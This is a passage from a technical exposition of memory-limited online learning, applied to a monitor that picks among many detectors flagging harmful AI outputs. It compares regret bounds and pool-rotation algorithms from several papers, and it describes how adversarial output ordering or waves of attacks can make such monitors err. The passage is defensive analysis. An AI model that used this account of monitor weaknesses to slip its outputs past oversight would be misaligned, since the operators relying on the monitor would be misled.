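Since R = δT, this bound is equivalent to R ≥ √(nT/S). The table gives its values for the running example, with n = 100,000 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Words of memory S | Total regret √(nT/S) | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31,600 | 3.2% |
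| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Halving the regret takes four times the memory. Known algorithms achieve this tradeoff up to logarithmic factors, both in random order and, as Peng and Rubinstein show, in arbitrary order. Adaptive adversaries can force the monitor to use more memory.

The table is a better guide to how regret scales than to its exact size. It leaves out a factor of √(ln n / 2), so its last row gives 1,000 where the regret bound for multiplicative weights with a full record is 2,400. The constants in the lower bound are much looser. Including them divides the minimum memory by more than 10,000, and by a further constant that Srinivas and colleagues leave unspecified, so the proof doesn't give a usable minimum in bytes for a monitor of this size.

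Later papers by Woodruff and Zhou and by Braverman and colleagues misquote the memory that the 2022 algorithm for random order needs. They give it as nT/R, but the original formula is n/(δ²T), which equals nT/R². For a total regret of 10,000, the original formula gives 1,000 words of memory, while the misquoted one gives 10 million, or 100 times the number of detectors.

### Whether real detectors resemble the hard case

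The proof of the lower bound uses an extreme case, in which the best detector is right 53.5% of the time and the others are useless. No operator would deploy such a set of detectors. The bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee lower regret on all traffic, but a monitor with good detectors might still do much better.

Woodruff, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for Learning with Experts*, attribute the difficulty to the number of mistakes M that the best detector makes. If M is small enough, about n/(δT) words of memory are enough, even if the data arrive in arbitrary order. In the running example with δ = 0.01, this is 10 words instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

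However, "small enough" means at most about δ²T mistakes, which is 100 in a million rounds. Srinivas and colleagues include constants and logarithms that lower the limit to below one mistake, so at this δ the guarantee covers only a perfect detector. A detector with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes. Real detectors probably fall between the two extremes.

Woodruff and colleagues show that a monitor that uses no randomness needs memory of order nM/(δT), which grows in proportion to M, the number of mistakes the best detector makes. A simple method achieves this up to logarithmic factors. With δ = 0.01, the requirement is about 10 words per mistake, so the monitor needs about 10,000 words if the best detector makes 1,000 mistakes. If that detector makes 10,000 mistakes, the monitor needs about 100,000 words, which saves nothing over a full record.

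Randomized monitors should need less memory. No theorem here proves how much less, but a rough calculation suggests a modest saving. If detectors are wrong about 5% of the time, their results vary less than coin flips do, so measuring their error rates to the same precision takes about a fifth as many rounds. The memory needed would presumably fall by a similar factor.

The saving could be much larger if many detectors are nearly as good as the best. This is plausible in the running example, where neighbouring thresholds of one probe give almost the same verdicts. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 detectors have an average loss within 0.005 of the best. A random sample of 1,000 detectors then has a 99% chance of including at least one of these. Running ordinary multiplicative weights on just this sample would give a regret of at most about 6,900, of which 5,000 is because the sample may lack the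 very best detector and 1,900 is for learning which one to follow. This is less than the 10,000 in the table for the same number of words, and it holds for any order of the outputs. Before choosing a more complicated algorithm, an operator should check on past data how many detectors come close to the best.

The hard case is also less relevant when harm is rare, because the mask randomizes its labels, making half of them "unsafe". In the earlier example with 1% harmful outputs, a monitor that flags nothing makes 10,000 mistakes, so its regret is at most 10,000 however good the detectors are. This monitor needs no memory, yet its bound is lower than the table's 31,600 for 100 words of memory and equal to the figure for 1,000 words. A low-memory guarantee of 10,000 or more is therefore not useful for this traffic.

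### Reporting which detectors are reliable

An operator may want the monitor to report which detectors are reliable, perhaps to decide which to retrain or switch off. A monitor with low regret may still be unable to do this. It may have followed many detectors, each while that detector was doing well, without ever tracking the one with the best overall record. The detectors in its memory at the end may just be those that did well recently.

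If there is only one monitor, it can keep the full record. Even with a million customers, one full record of their combined traffic can show which detectors are best overall, but identifying the best detector for each customer is difficult.

A shortlist of detectors is often enough. With 100 words of memory per customer, the monitor can keep a total for each of 100 chosen detectors and compute their exact error rates. These totals don't show whether a detector outside the list is better.

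If the rounds arrive in random order, the monitor can also search through all the detectors in batches. In the running example, it could test batches of about 1,200 detectors for about 12,000 rounds per batch and keep the best detector found so far. With 95% confidence, every measured error rate would be within 0.025 of the true one, so the chosen detector's error rate would be within 0.05 of the best detector's. On live traffic the results could be misleading, because a batch tested during a quiet week will look better than one tested during a wave of attacks.

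The safest option is to store the labelled outputs and evaluate the detectors later. The lower bounds apply to a monitor that sees each round only once. With an archive, an operator who has room for 1,000 totals can go through the data 100 times, evaluating a different 1,000 detectors each time, and get exact totals for all 100,000. This takes more disk space and computation but little working memory.

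Privacy rules may limit how long an operator can keep users' text. Braverman and colleagues mention the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as an example. With probes, the operator can store the scores and labels without the text. At 4 bytes per score, storing 2,000 scores for each of a million outputs takes 8 GB.

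## Rotating pools of detectors

Srinivas and colleagues gave two algorithms that predict well with little memory, one for random order and one for arbitrary order. Both follow and keep records on only a small, randomly chosen pool of detectors. When the pool does badly, the monitor erases its records and draws a new pool at random from all n detectors, so the new pool may include some of the old detectors.

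Using a pool also reduces computation, because the monitor only has to run the detectors in it. If the detectors were separate language models of similar size, a pool of 1% of them would need about 1% of the computation. The saving is smaller with probes, because each probe's score is used with 50 thresholds. In the running example, a random pool of 1,000 detectors still requires running about 790 of the 2,000 probes.

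The difficult part is deciding when a pool has failed. A monitor that waits too long to drop a pool spends too much time using poor detectors, but one that drops pools too soon may discard the best detector after a few unlucky mistakes. How soon it can drop a pool depends on the order in which the outputs arrive.

### The algorithm for random order

Suppose for now that the monitor knows the best detector's error rate, M/T. The algorithm then works like this:

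1. Draw a pool of k detectors at random, where k is of the order of n(ln n)²/(δ²T).
2. In each round, run multiplicative weights on the pool alone, with a learning rate of δ/2.
3. After each round, compare every pool detector's total loss with an allowance of (M/T)s + 4√(s ln T), where s is the number of rounds since the monitor drew the pool.
4. If every detector in the pool has exceeded the allowance, draw a new pool and start again with equal weights.

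The first part of the allowance is what the best detector would lose in s average rounds, and the second part is a margin for bad luck. The table shows the allowance for a million rounds when the best detector is wrong 5% of the time.

| Rounds since the draw | Mistakes allowed | Error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 520 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1,990 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 9,700 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 64,900 | 6.5% |

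The monitor discards terrible pools quickly and mediocre ones slowly. A pool of 1,000 detectors lasts about 1,300 rounds if they all guess at random, and about 100,000 rounds if each is wrong 10% of the time.

### Why a pool with the best detector survives

When rounds come in random order, any stretch of s rounds is a random sample of all the rounds, so the best detector's error rate in that stretch is probably close to its overall rate. Srinivas and colleagues quantify this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. The probability that the best detector has exceeded the allowance is at most 1/T² at any given moment, so the probability that it ever does so over all T rounds is at most 1/T, or one in a million here. Once the monitor draws a pool that includes the best detector, it almost certainly keeps that pool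 to the end.

The argument requires only the best detector's losses to be in random order, so the other detectors can fail in any pattern. Later work builds on this point.

The margin is much wider than necessary. With a factor of 4, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability below 1/T³¹. A factor of 1.23 would keep the chance of ever discarding the best detector below 1/T, even allowing for every round in which the pool might have started.

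The choice of factor makes a large difference in practice. Suppose one detector is wrong 5% of the time and the other 99,999 guess at random. A pool of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including the good detector, so the monitor goes through about 100 pools before finding it. With a factor of 4, this search adds about 60,000 mistakes. With a factor of 1.23, each useless pool lasts only about 190 rounds, and the search causes about 8,400 extra mistakes. An operator should therefore choose the factor by testing it on past data rather than copy the constant from the proof.

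### Where the space bound comes from

The size of the pool follows from how many pools the monitor can afford to go through. Call this number r.

Until its last round, every pool contains at least one detector within the allowance. The best detector in a pool that lasts s rounds therefore loses at most (M/T)s + 4√(s ln T) + 1. Over all r pools, the first terms add up to M, the loss of the best detector overall. The second terms add up to at most 4√(rT ln T), a total reached when all the pools last equally long. Multiplicative weights adds about (2 ln k)/δ for each pool, because it restarts learning with each one, and δ/2 for each unit of loss by the pools' best detectors.

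These losses stay below δT only if r, the number of draws, is at most of the order of δ²T/ln n, treating ln n and ln T as similar in size. The pool size k must be large enough that the best detector almost certainly appears in at least one of those draws. Each draw includes it with probability k/n, so all r draws miss it with probability (1 − k/n)ʳ, or roughly e^(−kr/n), which is tiny once kr/n is a few times ln n. With r at this limit, solving for k gives about n(ln n)²/(δ²T), which matches the lower bound of n/(δ²T) up to logarithmic factors.

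Before each draw, the new pool has a k/n chance of containing the best detector, whatever has happened so far. But the chance is no longer simply k/n if we already know how many pools the monitor went through. The monitor keeps a pool for good once it contains the best detector, so that detector can normally appear only in the last pool. If we know that there were 50 pools, we therefore can't treat the 50th as an ordinary random draw. Srinivas and colleagues instead follow the draws in sequence and use the chance before each one.

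### What the guarantee is worth

The theorem applies only if δ is greater than 4(ln n)/√T. In the running example, this threshold is 4.6%, or 46,000 more mistakes than the best detector, compared with 2,400 for a full record. A 1% guarantee would require more than 21 million labelled outputs.

The constants in the proof also make the pool larger than the formula suggests. At δ = 0.1, n(ln n)²/(δ²T) is about 1,300 detectors. But the margins of r pools can add up to 14,900√r mistakes, so 45 pools could use up the entire allowed regret of 100,000. For a 99% chance that at least one of the 45 pools includes the best detector, each pool would need about 9,700 detectors.

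The minimum δ is higher in the cases given earlier as reasons to save memory. For a customer with 10,000 labelled outputs, it is 46%, which is hardly better than random guessing. With 5 billion pairs of detectors and a million rounds, it is 8.9%.

The algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, especially with a narrower margin, but it has a weakness when many detectors are mediocre. If the best detector is wrong 5% of the time and all the others 10%, a pool of 1,000 lasts about 100,000 rounds with the original margin. In a million rounds, the monitor goes through only about ten pools and has roughly a 10% chance of drawing the best detector, so its regret is likely to be about 50,000.

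### Finding the best detector's error rate

The allowance depends on M/T, which the monitor doesn't know in advance. Srinivas and colleagues find it by binary search, using an early part of the traffic:

1. Set aside the first δT rounds and divide them into about 2 log₂(1/δ) equal stretches.
2. Start with a guess of 50% for the best detector's error rate.
3. In each stretch, run the pool algorithm with the current guess and note the lowest error rate of any detector it tracks.
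4. If the guess is more than a factor of 1 + δ above this rate, lower it. If it is below 1 − δ times the rate, raise it. The first change is 25 percentage points, and each later step is half as large.
5. Keep the final guess for the rest of the run.

With δ = 0.1 and a best detector that is wrong 5% of the time, the guesses would ideally be 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.3%, 3.1% and 4.7%. The search would stop there because 4.7% is close enough. Even if the monitor is wrong throughout the search, it makes only δT more mistakes, so the average regret rises by at most δ.

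The search works this well only if the monitor finds a detector close to the best in each stretch, and the stretches may be too short for that. In the running example, each stretch would have about 15,000 rounds. In the proof, the pool algorithm runs in each stretch with a target regret of 0.01, for which the theorem requires more than 21 million rounds.

Estimating the error rate from an archive of labelled outputs would be more practical, and it is better to guess slightly low. If the estimate is one percentage point too high, the monitor may accept detectors that are a point worse, causing as many as 10,000 extra mistakes in a million rounds. An estimate one point too low does little harm, because the original margin covers the difference for the first 2.2 million rounds.

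### Random order compared with independent draws

Random order lies between independent draws and arbitrary order, but much closer to independent draws. It differs from them only in that each round comes up exactly once, while independent draws can repeat a round. This doesn't affect the pool algorithm, because it relies only on averages over stretches of rounds, which stabilize in both cases.

Other algorithms can work on independent draws but fail on a shuffled set. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2025) constructs one that follows a single detector until that detector's loss repeats an earlier value or is not one of 1/T, 2/T, …, 1, and then switches to follow-the-leader.

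With a million independent draws, the monitor switches after at most about 1,250 rounds on average, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. But if the detector's losses in the shuffled set are 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1, each occurring once, no value repeats. The monitor then stays with this detector and loses ½ per round on average, even if another detector never loses anything.

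The example is artificial, and it can't arise when every loss is 0 or 1, because the monitor would switch within two rounds. Bernasconi and colleagues also give a general way to adapt algorithms designed for independent draws to random order. The monitor divides the run into blocks that double in length. Before each block, it randomly samples past losses with replacement and runs the algorithm on the samples. During the block, it follows each detector as often as the algorithm chose it on those samples. They conclude that the best achievable regret is typically about the same for random order as for independent draws.

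### What random order makes easier besides memory

For ordinary prediction with a full record, random order helps little, since multiplicative weights already does well in any order. Bernasconi and colleagues study harder versions of the problem, where order matters a lot. Several of these versions resemble difficulties a monitor could face.

Loading a different language model into memory takes time, so an operator may want to change detectors rarely. Suppose each change adds as much loss as one mistake, and the monitor learns only the loss of the detector it follows. The lowest possible regret over T rounds then grows as T^(2/3) if the rounds come in arbitrary order, and as √T if they come in random order. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of detectors. When the order is random, the monitor can divide the rounds into blocks,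 use each remaining detector for one long stretch per block, and drop those that are clearly worse than the best.

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of outputs, and some detectors send them more than others. If outputs arrive in arbitrary order, no method can guarantee low regret without risking going far over this budget. A method can stay within the budget when the order is random, with regret of about 1/ρ² + √T/ρ, where T is the number of rounds (one output each) and ρ is the budget per round. This bound is less helpful when the budget is tight. If reviewers can see 1% of a million outputs, the second term alone is 100,000.

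If labels arrive d rounds late, the delay adds about d to the regret when the order is random, ignoring logarithmic factors, but multiplies the regret when the order is arbitrary.

**Choosing a threshold freely.** The running example allows 50 thresholds for each probe, but an operator might want to allow any number. If outputs can arrive in arbitrary order, no monitor can then guarantee low regret against all of these rules. An adversary can keep choosing outputs whose scores fall between thresholds that have made no mistakes so far, and make the monitor wrong about half the time while some threshold remains perfect. In learning theory terms, thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force.

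When outputs arrive in random order, the regret bound depends instead on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of outputs that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds on one score it is only 1, because no threshold can mark a low-scoring output as unsafe and a higher-scoring one as safe. Bernasconi and colleagues show that a monitor in this setting can use whichever rule has made the fewest mistakes so far. Its regret is at most 8√(dT ln(T/d)), where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of rounds, or about 30,000 for one probe and a million rounds. Multiplicative weights on 50 fixed thresholds has a bound of about 1,400, so allowing every threshold is worthwhile only if the 50 leave large gaps between them.

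In *From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model*, Sakaue and Yoshida (2026) look for regret bounds that depend on the best option's total loss instead of the number of rounds. For a list of detectors, such bounds are already known and hold whatever order the outputs arrive in. If the best detector makes M = 10,000 mistakes in the running example, multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.034 has a regret of at most about 680, while the general bound is 2,400. An operator who has a rough estimate of M should use it to set the learning rate.

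Sakaue and Yoshida extend such bounds to problems where the learner has no list to choose from, such as fitting a regression or grouping data into clusters. The learner runs an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data so far and uses the answer in the next round. This works when the data arrive in random order, if removing one randomly chosen data point hardly changes the answer on average. More accurate algorithms tend to be more sensitive to single points, so Sakaue and Yoshida choose a new accuracy level in each round to balance accuracy against sensitivity. Their approach could be relevant to an operator who wants to fit a weighted combination of probe scores, though they don't study monitoring.

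Neither paper's method is designed to save memory. The rehearsals use stored losses from earlier rounds, and Sakaue and Yoshida's learner reuses all the past data. Both methods suit an operator who shuffles and replays a stored archive. Live outputs must go to users as they arrive, so the operator can't shuffle them, and whether their order is roughly random is an empirical question.

### How a good early record hides later mistakes

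When outputs arrive in arbitrary order, even the best detector can err unusually often for a long stretch. If the monitor draws that detector just before such a stretch, the detector will exceed any allowance based on its average error rate, and the monitor will discard it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use a different algorithm, which requires that the best detector is almost never wrong.

Rotating pools build on majority elimination, a classical method for yes-or-no verdicts. The monitor begins with all the detectors, follows the majority vote, and deletes every detector that is wrong. Each wrong vote deletes at least half the remaining detectors, so 100,000 detectors run out after at most 17 wrong votes. When none are left, the monitor restores them all. This happens only if every detector, including the best one, has made a mistake since the last restart, so the monitor makes at most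 about 17 mistakes for each mistake of the best detector, plus 17.

Deleting a detector after a single mistake is too harsh when the pool is small, because the monitor would soon lose the best detector and might not draw it again for a long time. It seems natural to tolerate some mistakes and delete a detector only when its error rate since it was drawn reaches a fixed limit.

Srinivas and colleagues give an example of why this fails. A pool has 100 detectors, and the monitor deletes any detector that has been wrong in half the rounds since the draw. All the detectors are right for the first 50 rounds. Then half of them are wrong in every round until the monitor deletes them in round 100, and half of the rest are wrong in every round from then until round 200. The table continues this pattern until the pool is empty, counting a tied vote as a mistake.

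| Rounds | Detectors in the pool | Wrong in every round | Monitor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 51–100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 25 | 13 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 12 | 6 | 400 |
| 801–1,600 | 6 | 3 | 800 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 3 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 3,201–6,400 | 1 | 1 | 3,200 |
| Total | | | 6,350 |

The monitor is wrong in 99% of the rounds, although no detector's error rate ever exceeds 50%. Each detector is right at first, so it can be wrong later without its error rate passing that limit. By then the pool is smaller, so fewer wrong detectors are enough to decide the vote.

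Something similar could happen to a monitor after a quiet period. Detectors that never flag anything make no errors while all outputs are safe. If every later output were harmful, their overall error rate would reach 50% only once the attack had lasted as long as the quiet period.

One possible fix is to restart the count whenever the pool has shrunk by half, so that earlier accuracy no longer counts. But if a restart comes just before one of the best detector's rare mistakes, that detector's error rate since the restart would be high enough for the monitor to delete it. If outputs arrive in arbitrary order, this could happen after every restart.

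### A stricter rule for deleting detectors

The solution is to keep counting from the draw but allow far fewer mistakes. For a target regret of δ, the algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a pool of 16n(ln n)²/(δT) detectors.
2. In each round, follow the majority vote of the pool.
3. Delete any detector whose error rate since the draw reaches δ/(8 ln n).
4. When the pool is empty, draw a new one.

In the running example with δ = 0.2, the pool has about 1,060 detectors. The monitor deletes a detector when its error rate reaches about 0.22%, so a single mistake in its first 460 rounds is enough for deletion.

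Detectors can still build up credit under this rule, but this leads to only a limited number of monitor mistakes. Suppose the pool has between 250 and 500 detectors left after s rounds. The vote is wrong only if at least half of them are wrong, so each monitor mistake involves at least 125 detector mistakes. Each of the at most 500 detectors can have made only about 0.0022s + 1 mistakes. The monitor therefore makes at most about 4 × (0.0022s + 1) mistakes while the pool is in this size range.

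The same limit applies each time the pool halves. A pool of 1,060 detectors can halve at most 11 times before it is empty, so the monitor makes at most about 0.1s + 46 mistakes over the pool's lifetime. In general, the limit is δs/2 + 4 ln n. The factor of ln n in the deletion rule compensates for the number of halvings.

### Counting bad starting times

The first part of this limit adds up to 100,000 mistakes over a million rounds, half of what a regret of 0.2 permits. The other 100,000 allow for about 2,170 pools at 46 mistakes each. The remaining step is to show that the monitor rarely needs that many pools.

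Srinivas and colleagues call a round bad if the monitor would eventually delete the best detector after drawing it in that round. Each bad round starts a stretch of rounds in which the best detector's error rate is at least 0.22%. We can choose some of these stretches so that they cover all the bad rounds without overlapping. The best detector is wrong in at least 0.22% of the rounds in the chosen stretches, so there are at most about 460 bad rounds for each mistake it makes.

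If the best detector makes two mistakes in total, there are at most 921 bad rounds. In the worst case, the monitor draws a new pool in each and gains nothing.

All other pools start in good rounds. If one of these includes the best detector, the monitor never deletes that detector and never needs another pool. Each of these pools has about a 1.06% chance of including it, so the chance that 1,086 such pools all miss it is about 1 in 100,000. The monitor therefore almost certainly uses at most about 2,010 pools, within the limit of 2,170.

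With three mistakes, there could be 1,382 bad rounds and the total could exceed the limit. The proof therefore works only if the best detector makes at most two mistakes in a million rounds. In general, the number of mistakes, M, can be at most δ²T/(128(ln n)²). The theorem in the full version of the paper has δ where the proof has δ², which would allow 11 mistakes. But 11 mistakes could produce about 5,000 bad rounds, far too many for the proof to work.

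### A weighted version that tolerates more mistakes

Srinivas and colleagues also give a version for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, where a majority vote makes no sense. In this version, the monitor runs multiplicative weights on the pool with a learning rate of 1/2. It keeps the whole pool until every detector's average loss since the draw is above δ/8, then replaces all the detectors at once.

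This version is also better for yes-or-no verdicts. With δ = 0.2, it replaces a pool only when every detector has an error rate above 2.5%, and the best detector can make 27 mistakes instead of two in a million rounds. The pool is slightly larger, at about 1,270 detectors.

The improvement comes from preventing credit from building up. In the 100-detector example, one detector makes no mistakes in the first 3,200 rounds. Multiplicative weights shifts weight towards it and makes at most about 9 mistakes on average in those rounds, while the majority vote makes 3,150.

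Even so, neither version gives a useful guarantee in the running example. A regret of 0.2 allows up to 200,000 mistakes, 20 times as many as a monitor makes by flagging nothing when 1% of the outputs are harmful. More data would not let the best detector have a higher error rate, because the limit on that rate depends on δ and n but not on T. If the best detector makes more than about 170 mistakes in a million outputs, the weighted version is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

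Real detectors make far more mistakes than that. Srinivas and colleagues left open what a monitor can achieve when rounds come in arbitrary order and the best detector is wrong in a fixed fraction of them, such as 1%. Peng and Zhang answered this later in 2022 with an algorithm that chooses its pool differently. Its average regret shrinks towards zero over a long enough run, even though its memory is much smaller than n.

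## Choosing which detectors to keep when the order is arbitrary

Peng and Zhang divide the run into periods of equal length. At the start of each period, the monitor adds some randomly drawn new detectors to its pool. During the period it runs multiplicative weights on the pool, starting from equal weights, and at the end it decides which detectors to evict. The pool therefore changes gradually, whereas Srinivas and colleagues' monitor starts again with a new pool once the old one has failed.

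Within a period, the monitor does nearly as well as the best detector in its pool. It must still keep a pool that does nearly as well as the best of all n detectors, even though it knows nothing about the detectors outside the pool.

### Why the lowest average loss is a poor guide

Peng and Zhang describe a pattern in which the obvious approach, keeping the detectors with the lowest average loss since they joined, fails. Suppose detector X is wrong in 10% of the rounds in every period. All the other detectors are wrong in 5% of the rounds in every third period and in 50% of the rounds in the other periods. X is by far the best, since the others are wrong 35% of the time overall.

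Suppose the monitor draws 100 new detectors per period and can keep 100. In every third period, the new detectors finish with an average loss of 5%, so they all rank above X and the monitor evicts it. With 100,000 detectors to draw from, the monitor draws X again only about once in 1,000 periods, and then evicts it within three periods. The monitor is wrong about 35% of the time.

Attacks that come in waves could produce a similar pattern. Between waves, new detectors that rarely flag anything would rank above a detector that catches attacks but has a low, steady rate of false alarms.

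### Letting older detectors displace newer ones

Peng and Zhang's solution is to give weight to how long a detector has been in the pool. At the end of each period, the monitor does the following:

1. Among the detectors it drew for this period, it keeps only the one with the lowest loss.
2. It compares every pair of detectors in the pool over the time since the newer one joined.
3. It evicts the newer detector if the older one's average loss over that time is at most ε higher, where ε is a tolerance such as 0.1.

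The older detector is said to dominate the newer one. A newer detector can never displace an older one, so a lucky start no longer helps. In the example, if X joins in a period when the others do badly, their average loss from then on never falls below 27.5%. That is well above X's 10% loss plus the tolerance, so X stays permanently.

The rule keeps the pool small without setting a limit on its size. If two detectors both survive, the older one's average loss since the newer one joined must exceed the newer one's by more than ε. Either the older one's average over its whole stay is also higher, or its losses before the newer one joined were low for long enough to bring that average down. So each survivor has either a higher average loss or a longer stay than the next newer one.

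To turn this into a number, give each survivor a score equal to its average loss plus the natural logarithm of the number of periods it has spent in the pool. From each survivor to the next older one, this score rises by more than ε. With 10,000 periods it can't exceed 1 + ln 10,000, or about 10.2, so with ε = 0.1 there are at most 103 survivors. (This is a slightly tightened version of Peng and Zhang's proof, which gives (4/ε) ln T, or about 550.)

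The monitor compares each pair of detectors from the moment the newer one joined, so it has to store more than one number per detector. For each pair, it needs the older detector's loss since that moment. For 103 detectors, this is about 5,400 numbers, or 5% of a full record.

### Counting the unlucky periods

To see why such a small pool is good enough, suppose the best detector joins at the start of some period. Only detectors already in the pool can ever evict it. Whether they do depends on the current pool and the outputs still to come, but not on later random draws.

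Suppose the monitor would eventually evict the best detector if it joined the pool. Then some older detector stays in the pool until that eviction, and its average loss over the whole stretch is at most ε higher than the best detector's. The monitor can follow that older detector whether or not the best one joins, so the monitor loses little. The same argument then applies from the next period.

Now suppose the monitor would keep the best detector for the rest of the run if the random draw included it. If the draw misses it and contains nothing that does better in this period, the period is unlucky, and the monitor may be wrong in every round of it. Each such period had a chance of 100 in 100,000 of bringing in the best detector permanently, so on average there are at most about 1,000 unlucky periods.

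The table adds up the regret for the running example, with ε = 0.1 and 10,000 periods of 100 rounds each, which is close to the best period length.

| Source of regret | Mistakes at most |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.1 in every round | 100,000 |
| Learning the weights afresh in each period | 163,000 |
| 1,000 unlucky periods of 100 rounds | 100,000 |
| Total | 363,000 |

An average regret of 36% is useless, and longer runs can reduce it only partly. They shrink the last two rows as a share of all rounds, but the first row always allows an average regret of ε. Reducing ε to 0.01 would let the pool grow to about 1,000 detectors. The monitor would then need more than 500,000 numbers for the pairs, five times as many as in a full record.

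### Narrowing the range of losses

Peng and Zhang get below this limit by applying the method recursively. They replace each detector with a combination of that detector and the basic method, using multiplicative weights to choose between the two. A combination can't do much worse than the basic method, which it can always follow. It usually can't do much better either, because the basic method is already within about ε of every detector, and they cut off the exceptions. The combinations' losses therefore differ by about ε instead of 1, so the monitor can compare them with a tolerance of ε² while keeping a pool of about the same size. Repeating this lowers the tolerance further.

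If the monitor can store about nᵃ words, where a is between 0 and 1, the final regret is about n²T^(2/(2+a)), ignoring logarithmic factors. This was the first low-memory guarantee for arbitrary order that didn't require a detector that makes almost no mistakes.

However, the factor n² is 10 billion in the running example. With a = 1/2, it takes about 10⁵⁰ rounds for the bound to fall below T, the regret of a monitor that is always wrong.

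### Keeping one total per detector

*Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (Aamand, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler comparison. The monitor tracks each detector's total loss since it arrived, and evicts a newer detector if an older one's total is at most 1 + ε times the newer one's.

This comparison puts the older detector at a disadvantage because its total includes losses from before the newer one joined. If that total is low enough, the older detector's loss during the newer one's stay must also be low enough, so the eviction is safe. The monitor now needs to store only one total and one arrival time per detector.

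The pool stays small because each surviving detector's total is more than 1 + ε times the total of the next newer survivor, and no total can exceed the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, about 145 detectors can survive with ε = 0.1 and about 1,400 with ε = 0.01. With a 1% tolerance, the monitor therefore stores a few thousand numbers instead of more than 500,000.

The tolerance is also a percentage of the detector's losses, not of the number of rounds. If the best detector makes 10,000 mistakes in the running example, a tolerance of 1% adds about 100 mistakes, compared with 10,000 under Peng and Zhang's rule.

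The length of a period is still a compromise. Long periods give multiplicative weights more time to identify the good detectors in the pool. Short periods let the monitor draw new detectors more often, and an unlucky period does less harm when it is short. Aamand and colleagues therefore run pools with several period lengths at once and use multiplicative weights to choose among them. When a long period ends, the monitor copies the surviving detectors from the shorter-period pools into the longer-period pool.

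With these changes the regret is about n²T^(1/(1+a)). The table compares the two results. The last two columns show how many rounds it takes, with 100,000 detectors, for each bound to fall below T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Memory | Growth with T, Peng and Zhang | Growth with T, Aamand and colleagues | Rounds needed, Peng and Zhang | Rounds needed, Aamand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
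| n^(1/2) | T^(4/5) | T^(2/3) | 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| n^(3/4) | T^(8/11) | T^(4/7) | 10³⁷ | 10²³ |
| Close to n | T^(2/3) | T^(1/2) | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ |

The improvement is largest when the memory is close to n, where the regret grows as √T, as it does for multiplicative weights with a full record. But an operator with that much memory could keep the full record, and the factor n² remains, so the result matters more for theory than for monitoring.

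### When no single detector can stand in for the best one

Copying detectors between pools can go wrong. Aamand and colleagues give an example with five rounds and three detectors, of which F is the best.

| Detector | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

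D does as well as F in rounds 2 to 5, and E does as well as F in rounds 1 to 4, but neither does as well as F over all five rounds. So a detector can have good substitutes for overlapping stretches without having one for the whole run. Aamand and colleagues avoid this problem by protecting copied detectors in the shorter-period pool until the next long period ends.

In the example, a monitor that followed E for three rounds and then D would have lost only 1, the same as F. It could therefore do without F if it had both D and E and switched at the right time.

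### The covering rule

Peng and Rubinstein (2023) build their eviction rule on this idea. They compare a detector with a combination that uses the best other detector in each period, chosen in hindsight. The other detectors cover it, and the monitor can evict it, unless its total loss since it joined is more than 1 lower than the combination's.

The table shows an example with three detectors over four periods of 100 rounds.

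| Period | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Lower of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |

Detector C has the lowest total loss of the three, but the monitor evicts it because A and B cover it. They cover it since the better of the two in each period loses only 40 in all.

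This did no harm in the four periods shown. A monitor that runs multiplicative weights on A and B alone, and restarts each period, loses at most about 6 more per period than the better of the two. Its expected total loss is at most 64, compared with 80 for C.

However, the comparison covers only past rounds, so C may do better than A and B later. For example, if A and B both lose 40 in every period from the fifth onwards while C still loses 20, the monitor loses at least 20 more per period than C until it draws C again or finds something as good. The monitor can't foresee this. The proof only limits how often it can happen, again by counting the periods in which the monitor would have kept the best detector if it had drawn it.

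The example simplifies the formal rule in two ways. It assumes that the monitor first tests C after the fourth period, although a test after the first would already have removed C, because its loss was 20 and A's was 10. It also lets the combination switch between A and B in every period. In the formal rule, the combination can switch only when one of the detectors used in the test joined the pool, so the table fits if other such detectors joined at the start of periods 2, 3 and 4. If no detector joined after C, the monitor could compare C only with A alone or B alone, each with a total loss of 100, and C would stay. This restriction saves memory because the monitor needs to store only each detector's total loss between arrivals, not its loss in every period.

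### Why few detectors survive

Because a combination is so hard to beat, very few detectors can remain once the monitor has evicted every detector that the others cover. We can see this by starting with the newest survivor and working backwards:

- The newest survivor must have lost over 1 less than any older detector since it joined, or that older detector would cover it.
- The second-newest must beat a combination that follows some older detector until the newest one joins and then follows the newest. It is already more than 1 behind in the second part, so it must be more than 2 ahead in the first.
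- By the same reasoning, the third-newest must be more than 4 ahead of every older detector between its own arrival and that of the second-newest, and the next more than 8 ahead.

The required lead doubles each time and can't exceed the number of rounds, so at most 21 detectors can survive in a million rounds, compared with 103 under Peng and Zhang's rule with ε = 0.1. The covering rule also gives up only 1 unit of loss per eviction instead of ε in every round.

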